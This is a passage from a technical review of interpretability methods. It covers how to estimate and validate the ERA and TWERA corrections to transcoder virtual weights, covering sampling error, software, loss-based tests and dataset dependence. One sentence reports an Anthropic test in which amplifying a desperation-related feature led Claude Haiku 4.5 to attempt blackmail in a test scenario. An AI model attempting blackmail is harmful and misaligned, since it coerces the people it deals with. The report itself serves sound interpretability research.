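Tokens from the same document are not independent draws. An article about chess may activate the same chess features dozens of times, and those tokens supply less information than the same number from different articles. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of the target's active tokens per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between the source's activations on those tokens. If T's 20 tokens came from four documents, with five in each, and $\rho$ were 0.5, the variance would triple and the 20 tokens would give about as much information as seven independent ones.

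Measuring the error is simpler than calculating it. A researcher can divide the text into, say, 20 batches without splitting any document, store each batch's totals separately, and see how much the score changes when each batch is left out in turn. Since the accumulation already runs in batches, this takes more storage but no more runs of the model.

Another option is to draw scattered tokens from a much larger body of text. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle their transcoder training data at the token level because training works significantly worse otherwise. A small sample of data shuffled this way would mostly avoid including several tokens from the same document. But the model has to process the context around a token to produce its activations, so this saves no computation unless the activations are already on disk.

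### How much text is enough

The amount of text needed depends on how rarely the target feature fires. The average feature in the large transcoder fires on about one token in 114,000, so observing 100 firings takes about 11 million tokens. If a source feature is active on 1% of the tokens where the target fires, observing ten joint firings takes 114 million tokens on average, and the error in the estimated weight is still at least 32%. Most features probably need more text than this, because a few very frequent features raise the average firing rate.

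Sorting by the score makes the errors worse at the top of the list. With thousands of candidate sources for a target, some will rank highly because the sample overestimated them. Pairs with large weights are the most prone to this. If B fired at 3 on just one of T's strong tokens, its TWERA would jump from 0 to 0.48, almost equal to C's 0.5. Requiring a minimum number of joint firings, such as ten, would keep B off the list. It would also remove rare connections that matter, so it's better to show the count beside the score than to delete those pairs silently.

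CircuitLens, the companion to the weights-only method WeightLens, uses a filter of this kind. To describe what makes a feature fire, it traces which earlier features and attention heads contribute on particular texts, and keeps only the contributors that appear in at least a set fraction of those texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also trace only a sample of the dataset. They record each feature's highest activation on every text, sort these values into 20 bins, and sample 100 texts, over-representing the sparsely filled bins.

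Sampling could also reduce the computation TWERA needs. After one pass to record where a target fires, a researcher could draw 100 of those tokens with probability proportional to $a_j$ and compute the source activations only on them. The unweighted average over the draws would estimate $S_{ij}$. The bins in CircuitLens would need reweighting for this, because their sampling probabilities are not proportional to $a_j$.

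### What a zero count means

If the source and target fire together at a true rate of $r$ per token, the chance of never seeing them do so in $N$ independent tokens is about $e^{-rN}$, which falls to 5% when $rN$ is 3. So if they never fire together in 150 million tokens, the rate is below about 2 in 100 million, at 95% confidence.

This limit is higher in practice because joint firings cluster. If they came in runs of ten within a document, the sample would show with the same confidence only that there are fewer than about three runs per 150 million tokens, so the limit would rise to 2 in 10 million.

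A rate per token is also hard to interpret without the target's firing rate. A more useful figure is the largest share of the target's tokens on which the source might be active. If the target fired $m$ times and the source was never active on those tokens, this share is about $3/m$, or about 0.23% for 1,300 firings. A source with B's weight and strength adds 6 when it fires, so its average contribution could be at most 0.014 per firing of the target. A zero count is then good evidence that the connection hardly matters on text like the sample.

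B's zero count is much weaker evidence, because T fired only 20 times. B could still be active on up to 14% of T's tokens. At 14%, its conditional attribution would be 0.83, higher than A's 0.75, so the sample can't rule out that B is T's largest source. For a target that fired only three times, the limit rises to 63%, and a zero count is almost no evidence.

A zero count doesn't show that the two features fire together less often than chance would predict, either. B fires on 5% of tokens, so if it were unrelated to T, they would overlap on one of T's 20 tokens on average, and on none of them 36% of the time. For two unrelated features that each fire at the average rate in the large transcoder, 150 million tokens should produce about 0.012 joint firings. A count of zero is therefore expected whether the source inhibits the target, has a harmless stray weight to it or has no connection with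 it. The sample would need around 39 billion tokens for chance alone to predict three joint firings, and seeing none would then begin to suggest a rate below chance. This makes counting co-activations a very inefficient way to find inhibition between rare features.

### Software

The main public library for this kind of work, *circuit-tracer*, doesn't appear to compute ERA or TWERA. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe it as an open-source implementation of attribution graphs that works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It takes one prompt at a time and returns the direct effects between the features active on it, which the user can prune, view and test by intervention. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0, which comes from a fork of the project, lists the same three functions (attribution, visualisation and intervention) and doesn't mention ERA, TWERA or any co-activation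 statistics.

The library does supply most of what the estimate needs. Its `get_activations` function returns the transcoder activations for a text, so a user could call it on each text and add the accumulation loop above. The user would still have to compute the virtual weights from the encoder and decoder vectors. Averaging the library's own graph edges would give a different result, because those edges include paths through attention heads and the frozen normalisation factors.

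*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer to compute attribution graphs. The library comes closer to what ERA needs because it already makes a single pass over a large body of text (10 million tokens in the paper's example) and collects the texts and tokens that most activate each feature. But it summarizes features only one at a time, and the paper doesn't describe any statistics for pairs of features or mention ERA or TWERA.

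The pass would cover enough text for a first estimate on the transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The transcoder has about a million features, and fewer than 100 were active per token by a third of the way through training, so the average feature would fire up to about 950 times in 10 million tokens. CLT-Forge can also store the model's activations on disk, so a later pass could skip running the model. But its 8-bit compression introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error, which could switch features near their thresholds on or off, changing the counts.

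Adding pair statistics would take some redesign, because CLT-Forge speeds up the pass by giving each worker a different subset of features. A worker can total the activations of its own features but has no data on which other features fired on the same token. The workers would have to exchange their lists of active features before updating any pair.

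## Tests against measured effects on outputs and loss

Computing ERA and TWERA on more text makes them more precise, but they can still rank the wrong connections first. Checking for this requires an independent measure of how much each connection matters. The most direct measure is how much the model's loss rises when a single virtual weight is set to zero. Researchers have measured this for every weight of a toy network and for a sample of the weights in a small transformer.

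### A toy network with a known circuit

Olah and colleagues wrote down a small circuit and trained a network to imitate it, so they knew in advance which connections should exist. The circuit turns 128 inputs into 128 outputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v).$$

The matrix $A$ has eight blocks of 16 features. Within a block, about one entry in ten is positive and the others are zero, so about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections exist. Each input is active 30% of the time. The constant $v$ is −0.1, so an output stays at zero unless its total input exceeds 0.1.

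The network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b).$$

Its virtual weights are the entries of $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. There are 16,384 of them, built from only 4,096 parameters.

Olah and colleagues counted a virtual weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then tested how well four scores that take little computation pick out the real weights: the raw weight, ERA, TWERA and frequency of use. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Matryoshka attribution* and defined frequency of use as the share of examples on which the input and the output are both active.

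Frequency of use does not depend on the weight. In the running example, the frequency is 2% for C, 1% for A and D, and zero for B and E, so C would still rank first if its weight were a thousandth as large.

The first comparison plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of the selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of the real weights that are selected. Olah and colleagues show the results as curves, but they don't give numbers or rank the four scores in the text. They also doubt that recall is the right measure. Real weights differ greatly in importance, so missing one can be far worse than missing another.

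Their second comparison therefore replaces recall with "loss gain", the sum of the loss increases caused by removing the selected weights one at a time. Suppose a network had four real weights, and removing each one would raise the loss by 0.5, 0.3, 0.0002 and 0.0002 respectively. A score that identified only the first two would have a recall of 50% but capture 99.95% of the loss gain. The team calls this second set of curves "much more promising", which implies that the real weights the scores miss tend to be those with the least effect on loss.

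The team calls the work preliminary, and one difficulty was finding a realistic toy model. They wanted real and stray weights to overlap in size, and stray weights to differ between two training runs, but they found no setting where both held after training converged.

Co-activation also separates true inputs from unrelated ones only weakly in this network. For example, an output might have only one true input, with a weight of 0.5. In the ideal circuit, the output fires when that input exceeds 0.2, and the input's mean is then 0.6. An unrelated input averages 0.15, because it is active 30% of the time at a mean strength of 0.5. ERA's statistic therefore favours the true input by a factor of four, while in a large transcoder the factor could be 100,000. Because the inputs fire so often and independently of one another, the toy network has hardly any unused connections like B's, which ERA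 and TWERA were mainly meant to remove.

### Removing many weights at once

Arora and colleagues made one change when they rebuilt the toy model. They left $W_{\text{down}}$ at its random starting values and trained only $W_{\text{up}}$ and the bias, because this reliably reproduced the overlap between real and stray weights.

Arora and colleagues also objected to the ground truth, which came from removing weights one at a time and so ignored how they interact. If two stray weights to the same output usually cancel, removing either one alone raises the loss, so both look useful, even though removing both would change nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore added a joint test, in which they kept only the $k$ highest-ranked weights, set the rest to zero, and measured the loss for each value of $k$.

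The paper compares the four scores with two methods that use the loss. Expected Gradients scales a component between zero and full strength and averages the slope of the loss along the way. Matryoshka Attribution, the paper's own method, learns a ranking by gradient descent. At each step it draws a random $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ top-ranked weights, fades out the rest, and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss.

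Both methods far outperformed all four scores at finding the nonzero entries of $A$, and were nearly perfect at finding weights whose individual removal raises the loss. In the joint test, the best version of Matryoshka Attribution reached a lower loss than "the true model", presumably the trained network with every weight in place. A ranking can only do this if it puts the harmful weights at the bottom, so that cutting them improves the predictions. The other methods did not sort the interference weights well.

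ERA and TWERA did poorly here, but the comparison favored the two methods that did best. Those methods used the correct outputs, and one of them trained on nearly the same quantity that the joint test measures. ERA and TWERA use only weights and activations, which don't show whether a connection makes a prediction better or worse. Learning a ranking also requires a trainable number for every virtual weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights but impossible for the $10^{14}$ pairs of features in a large transcoder.

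### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A language model has no known circuit to compare with, so *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* relies on two measured quantities instead. Its one-layer transformer has four attention heads and no layer normalisation, which lets the virtual weights reproduce the original calculation exactly once the transcoder's error is added back. There are six families of them:

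| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to output, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions in attention scores | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

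Effectiveness estimates how far a weight shifts the model's predictions. The model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Write $p_k$ for the probability of token $k$ and $u_k$ for the amount the weight adds to its logit. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(u)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_p(u) = \sum_k p_k u_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)^2.$$

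This approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Like the loss, it is measured in nats. The variance appears because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, and its variance would be zero.

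A direct weight to an output changes just one logit. If $w$ is the weight, $s$ the source's activation and $p$ the probability of the output token, the formula reduces to

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

Like ERA, this is a fixed factor from the weight multiplied by an average over text. The two compare term by term:

| Part | ERA | Effectiveness of a weight to an output |
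|---|---|---|
| Weight | $V_{ij}$ | $w^2$, half of it |
| Source | $a_i$ | $s^2$ |
| Target | $\mathbb{1}_j$: 1 if the target is active, otherwise 0 | $p(1-p)$: at most 0.25, and near 0 if the token is very unlikely or almost certain |
| Unit | target's activation, per token of text | nats, per token of text |

Squaring removes the sign, so effectiveness alone doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. It also favours rare strong contributions over frequent weak ones of the same total size. The target term serves the same purpose as ERA's indicator, but it varies gradually. Suppose a source is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens and has a weight of 2. If the output token has a probability of 0.3 on those tokens, the effectiveness is 0.0042. If the probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is 0.00000002, about 210,000 times smaller.

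For a weight into a feature, the formula uses the change in the feature's activation, $\Delta$ (the counterfactual attribution), and the feature's own effects on the logits, $v$:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)\big].$$

Unlike ERA and TWERA, the product of $\Delta$ and $v$ doesn't depend on the scale of the target, because doubling the target's activation doubles $\Delta$ and halves $v$.

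In the running example, suppose that $\mathrm{Var}_p(v)$ for T is 0.2 on every token.

| Source | ERA | Change in T | On how many tokens | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.00225 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.0005 |
| D | 0.015 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |
| E | 0 | −5 | 30 | 0.075 |

E moves from zero to first place. But if the model already gave one next token nearly all the probability whenever E fired, T would have little influence there. With a variance of 0.0002 on E's tokens, E's effectiveness would fall to 0.000075, the lowest of the four nonzero values. Scores that stop at the target feature would be the same in both cases.

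Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a single weight is removed, the same measurement that defined real weights in the toy network. For a direct weight to an output token, the change in loss at one position is

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{next}},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{next}}$ is 1 if the output token really does come next. Suppose the weight adds 2 to the logit of a token, bringing its probability to 0.3. Without the weight the probability would be 0.055. If the token comes next, removing the weight costs 1.70 nats. If it doesn't, removing the weight saves 0.30. The weight therefore helps on average if the token comes next more than 15% of the time.

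A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to estimate its average effect accurately. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random sample. The formula lets the calculation run with little compute for weights to outputs, but the other families require a lot of compute even in a model this small.

### Large weights, effective weights and harmful weights

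The stray weight from "IN" to "utions" came up when the researchers gave the model the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". The direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The correct token, "E", ranked first overall only because all three gave it a fairly high score.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The formula for helpfulness confirms that the weight is harmful. Because "utions" never comes next, the second term is always zero, and the first is negative whenever the weight is positive. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised continuations. For these top weights, sorting by helpfulness gives much the same result.

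Raw weights and effectiveness have very different distributions. For the weights from "IN", the median raw weight is about a third of the largest, so size hardly separates them. Effectiveness is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. All these weights have the same source, active on the same tokens, so the spread can come only from the square of the weight and from how plausible the output token is after "IN", according to the model. Squaring turns the factor of three between the median and largest weights into nine, so most of the rest must come from plausibility.

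This makes the list weaker evidence. Any score that multiplies by the target token's probability will tend to produce a list of plausible continuations, whatever the weights are. The agreement with helpfulness is better evidence, because helpfulness depends on which tokens actually came next.

Raw weights are sometimes useful without correction. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights to tokens such as "European". These large weights are helpful, and re-sorting by the corrected weights barely changes the list.

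Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest raw weights, which promote Arabic-script tokens, are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some of the feature's most harmful weights stay high on the list among the helpful ones. This can happen because the formula measures the size of a shift in the predictions and doesn't use the token that came next. A weight that makes the wrong token more plausible can even raise its own score, because $p(1-p)$ grows with $p$ until $p$ reaches one half. ERA and TWERA have the same limitation, since a source may push its target strongly on tokens where the target should be inactive.

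To see how common such weights are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. The corresponding gap for raw weights was smaller, and absent in some families.

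So effectiveness works best where its values are largest. This makes sense for a trained model, because training acts most strongly on the weights that strongly change the predictions.

### How many weights the model needs

If most virtual weights were interference, deleting them would leave a sparse model that people could read. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on held-out text. The full model's loss on that text is 3.38 nats.

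| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by less than 0.1. Removing the same number of weights by raw size raises the loss much more at every level. Selecting by raw size also does worse within each family of weights, except for negative weights from features to outputs.

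The remaining 15% of the virtual weights is still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Keeping only 1% would roughly match the original size, but the model performs badly at that level.

Helpfulness gives another estimate of how many weights the model needs. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% that were harmful on average. These percentages are less informative than they look because most of the values are very close to zero, where the sign is nearly random. Among the weights with any effect, only about 55% were positive. Even so, tens of percent were still helpful after the researchers excluded every weight whose 95% confidence interval included zero.

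The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. In the sample, the helpful weights together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

Losing 10% of the helpfulness is a lot, so the 2.43% figure is less encouraging for a sparse model than it sounds. Guessing every token with equal probability would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower. If the effects of single weights added up, losing 10% of that improvement would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats, and losing 1% would raise it by about 0.05. The second increase is close to the 0.07 nats that the pruned model lost with 15% of its weights. The comparison is only rough, because effects don't simply add up when many weights are removed at once.

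### ERA and TWERA as stand-ins for effectiveness

Turner and colleagues describe ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness. A connection with a large average effect on a feature will also have a large effect on the model's predictions, if that feature's own effects reach the output. They call their switch to effectiveness an improvement but advise readers not to make much of it, because the measures were quite similar.

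Their evidence is a plot of effectiveness against expected attribution for about 27,000 weights. For each panel, they took the 300 highest-scoring weights on each measure and 4,500 others. They report no correlation. The expected attribution in the plot is not quite ERA. They used counterfactual attributions for weights into features, to correct ERA's failure on inhibition. They used gradients of the output probabilities for weights to outputs, because outputs have no threshold for an indicator to detect.

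The second change builds in some of the similarity. The gradient of a token's probability with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, so the modified attribution for a direct weight should be

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,p(1-p)\big].$$

If the source is a token, $s$ is always 0 or 1, so $s^2$ equals $s$ and effectiveness is the modified attribution multiplied by $w/2$. Raw weights vary much less than the rest of the formula, so the two rankings were almost bound to be similar.

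The agreement therefore supports the general method of multiplying a weight by a statistic of its use, but it is weaker evidence for ERA as Ameisen and colleagues defined it. Turner and colleagues did not plot TWERA against helpfulness or use it to prune the model. They had no feature-to-feature weights, so they could not test either score in its original form.

Inhibitory (negative) weights account for about 30% of the total effectiveness in this model. Summed over all six families, their effectiveness is 1.59, compared with 3.62 for the positive weights. Most of these weights don't lead into features, so 30% isn't the share that ERA would miss, but a score that ignores inhibition is at a disadvantage.

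The reason to keep using ERA and TWERA is that they are easier to compute in large models. Turner and colleagues say that their own measures, apart from weights to outputs, do not extend well to frontier models, so proxies that take less computation may be useful. In a deep model, calculating the effectiveness of a connection between two features would require tracing the target's effects through every later layer. Tests on a one-layer model cannot establish how well a proxy that skips this step would work, because the model's features write directly to the outputs.

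### Predicting which features change an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a small test of whether a feature's strongest TWERA connections help predict how suppressing the feature affects outputs.

The motivating case is a pair of features that fire on the word "green". When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, it answered "Green". Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. Both features have similar top-activating texts and directly promote green-related words, but their TWERA lists differ. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second connects to features for writing hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code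 for green to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, exactly one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

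| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Texts and TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The TWERA lists helped more than the lists of promoted words, but not by much. In a group of four, one place in the ranking equals 0.33, so the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 is about a quarter of a place. Each group contributed six to ten rankings with the candidates in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't add independent cases. With only ten groups and no error bars, the true improvement could be larger or close to zero.

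The test also had no condition with connections ranked by raw virtual weight or by ERA, so it suggests that knowing a feature's downstream connections is useful, but not that the co-activation statistic improved the list. Anthropic gives one further example, about features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that feature led the model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers amplified it. This single case illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

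### A sharper score or a better basis

Turner and colleagues doubt that refining the score further would help much. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of what a single weight contributes, and by that measure tens of percent of the weights help the model. Removing weights by effectiveness can already reduce them to a similar share before the loss rises. They therefore argue that even a perfect score would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

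They think the real obstacle is the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose that tokens ending a word should generally raise the logits of tokens that begin a new one. If there are 500 tokens of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, connecting them directly takes 500,000 weights. Using one unit for each group reduces this to a single weight between the groups, plus 1,500 links that assign tokens to them. All 500,000 weights between tokens would be helpful, so no score could justify deleting them.

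Arora and colleagues found that a better ranking made a large difference in their toy network. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result above, because the toy circuit is sparse in its given basis by design, with 205 true connections out of 16,384, so a good enough ranking can find it. They also didn't include effectiveness in their comparison. Nobody has tried a jointly learned ranking on the virtual weights of the one-layer transformer. Measuring the helpfulness of single weights can't show how well such a ranking would do, since some weights may be helpful only because others are present.

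Training could also produce a sparser basis directly. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* masks virtual weights while the transcoder is learning its features, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Two features are then either connected or not, so there is no need to choose a score threshold afterwards.

The argument about density matters less to someone who reads only the ten strongest inputs of one feature, because they need the top of the ranking to be right and the number of weakly helpful weights further down doesn't affect them. In the one-layer model, effectiveness was most reliable at the top. Researchers could test whether TWERA is equally reliable there without a complete set of measurements. They could remove a few hundred feature-to-feature weights from a larger model, one at a time, and compare the changes in loss with the weights' TWERA scores. In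 2025, Olah and colleagues suggested testing easily computed scores this way.

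## Whether the corrected weights are still input-invariant

Measuring loss on one body of text does not show whether the same connections matter on another. Dunefsky and colleagues call $V_{ij}$ input-invariant because it is the same for every input, and they studied transcoders mainly for this property. ERA and TWERA multiply $V_{ij}$ by a statistic of a particular dataset, so whether the result is still input-invariant depends on how the term is defined.

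### Five meanings of the term

| What "input-invariant" could mean | $V_{ij}$ | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained parameters alone determine it | yes | no | no |
| One number applies to all prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| It stays the same when the dataset changes | yes | no | only in special cases |
| It gives the contribution on a single prompt | yes, after multiplying by $a_i$ | no | no |
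| It limits the contribution on every possible input | yes, given an upper limit on $a_i$ | no | no |

ERA and TWERA give one number for all prompts simply because they are averages, and the average of any quantity would do the same.

The entries for $V_{ij}$ ignore layer normalisation. They hold exactly in the one-layer model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* because that model has no layer normalisation.

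$V_{ij}$ is fixed once training ends, but it too depends on data because the transcoder learns its features from text. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.6 billion activation samples. Training on different text could produce different features, with different weights between them.

The activations of a transcoder's features vary with the input, as a sparse autoencoder's do, and only the connections between the features are fixed. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses "input-invariant" more loosely when it contrasts the "input-invariant features" of transcoders with the input-dependent features of sparse autoencoders. Its own attribution formula separates the input-dependent activations from the fixed connections.

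A fixed weight also has a fixed effect only on the target's pre-activation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. It derives the same product of activation and fixed weight, provided the target is among the features kept. A target with a high pre-activation can still be off because $k$ other features scored higher, so the source's effect on the target's activation depends on features unconnected to either.

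$V_{ij}$ can limit what a source does on inputs that nobody has tried. If no input can raise the source's activation above $M_i$, then on every input

$$|a_i V_{ij}| \le M_i\,|V_{ij}|.$$

If B can never fire above 3, for example, it can never add more than 6 to T through the residual-direct path. $M_i$ is hard to establish, because a feature could fire higher on other inputs than it does anywhere in the dataset. If the virtual weight is exactly zero, no limit on activation is needed, because the contribution through this path is always zero. TWERA isn't an upper limit on a feature's contribution, even on the dataset used to compute it. A's TWERA is 1.2, but A adds 1.5 to T every time it fires.

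### The running example on new text

Suppose researchers run the same model on a new text of 1,000 tokens. T fires at 4 on ten tokens, and B fires at 3 on five of them. B's TWERA is then

$$\frac{5 \times 3 \times 4\,/\,1000}{10 \times 4\,/\,1000} \times 2.0 = \frac{0.06}{0.04} \times 2.0 = 3.0.$$

On the original text, the corrected weight from B to T was 0. The model is the same, and B still adds 6 to T whenever B fires at 3, so the difference comes from T's other inputs. On the original text, those inputs must have totalled −6 or less on every token where B fired, because T stayed off. On the new text they total −2, so T fires at 4.

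If a dataset takes 90% of its tokens from the original text and 10% from the new one, B's scores are:

| Score of B to T | Original text | New text | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ERA | 0 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| ERA ÷ firing rate of T | 0 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| TWERA | 0 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

ERA mixes linearly. Write $\lambda$ for the new text's share of the tokens, and use the superscripts "old" and "new" for values on each text. Then

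$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{ERA}^{\text{old}}_{ij} + \lambda\,\text{ERA}^{\text{new}}_{ij}.$$

TWERA is also a weighted average of its values on the two texts, but the weights depend on how much the target fires in each:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = (1-w_j)\,\text{TWERA}^{\text{old}}_{ij} + w_j\,\text{TWERA}^{\text{new}}_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[a_j]}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[a_j] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[a_j]}.$$

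T's mean activation is 0.05 on the original text and 0.04 on the new one. The new text therefore gets a weight of $0.004/0.049$, or about 8.2%, and 8.2% of 3.0 is 0.24.

A small amount of specialised text can dominate the result. Suppose T fired at 4 on 500 of the new text's tokens and B at 3 on half of those. B's TWERA on the new text alone would still be 3.0. In the mixture it would be 2.45, because the new text would supply 82% of T's total activation from 10% of the tokens.

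Conversely, text on which the target never fires has no effect on TWERA. Adding 9,000 such tokens to the original text would cut A's ERA to T from 0.015 to 0.0015 and leave its TWERA at 1.2. This matters for features like the general "harmful request" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which typically fires in conversations. Adding encyclopedia articles to the sample would shrink every ERA into that feature but would hardly change the TWERA values. A different selection of harmful requests could change both. (On a text where the target never fires at all, ERA is zero and TWERA is undefined, because its denominator is zero.)

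TWERA's statistic is a weighted mean of the source's activations, so it lies between 0 and $M_i$ on any text. If B's highest possible activation is 3, its TWERA to T can be anywhere from 0 to 6, depending on the dataset. It reaches 6 on a text where T fires only when B's activation is 3. Changing the dataset can also change the ranking. If A doesn't fire on the new text, B overtakes A once that text makes up more than a third of the mixture, under both ERA and TWERA.

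In the running example, one set of weights and thresholds produces both rankings, so the difference between them doesn't show that T works differently on the two texts. Researchers who extract circuits from prompts face a similar problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that people commonly take structural differences between extracted circuits as evidence of distinct mechanisms, and they test that assumption.

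### The objection that TWERA depends on its dataset

Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that TWERA's reliability as a fully weight-based method is limited because its statistic comes from a dataset and, as Ameisen and colleagues found, can change the weights greatly.

Both premises are sound, so nobody can compute TWERA from the parameters alone. But the size of the correction doesn't show how much it would vary between, say, web pages, code and conversations.

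Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't report a comparison of TWERA across kinds of text, though one would be easy to make. Researchers could calculate TWERA for the same targets on each kind of text and count how many of the top 20 sources are the same. Comparing two samples of the same kind of text would show how much difference to expect from sampling error alone.

Their appendix attributes interference to context-dependent parts of the architecture, whereas Ameisen and colleagues attribute it to millions of features sharing one residual stream. On the second account, interference would occur even without attention heads, and a method that uses only weights would still have to deal with it.

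### What WeightLens does instead

WeightLens describes a feature by the tokens that trigger it and needs no dataset. Its candidates are the tokens it takes from strongly connected earlier features and every token whose embedding has an outlying inner product with the feature's encoder vector (at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 small, 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B). It then validates each candidate by running the model on it. WeightLens can also add tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but it has no way of validating those.

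The method produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers then had a language model grade the Gemma descriptions, alongside two sets of descriptions that other methods had written from each feature's most activating texts. Averaged over the ten layers in their results, the scores are:

| Question | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
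|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: can a language model use the description to write text that activates the feature? | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: does the feature fire more strongly on text that fits the description? | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: does it fire only on such text? | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: does changing the feature change the output as described? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

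WeightLens does best on clarity and worst on purity, as one would expect if many features respond both to a token and to contexts that no token describes. Faithfulness scores are close to zero for every method. The researchers suggest this is because other parts of the model compensate when one feature changes.

These results provide little evidence about TWERA, because they evaluate descriptions of features, not connections between them, and the comparison doesn't include descriptions built from TWERA. They do show that raw weights contain enough information to describe a substantial minority of features, and a majority in GPT-2 small.

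One layer-20 feature in Gemma, which responds to the word "all", has both misleading and meaningful weights. The tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. Its strong virtual weight from a layer-18 feature for "all" is meaningful. In the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature makes the second-largest contribution, just behind the embedding of "all". The researchers acknowledge that one prompt can't establish that the connection matters generally.

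The validation step can also reject too much. A layer-3 feature fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong weight from a layer-2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens discards those words because they don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own. Golimblevskaia and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether this connection is meaningful without looking at inputs.

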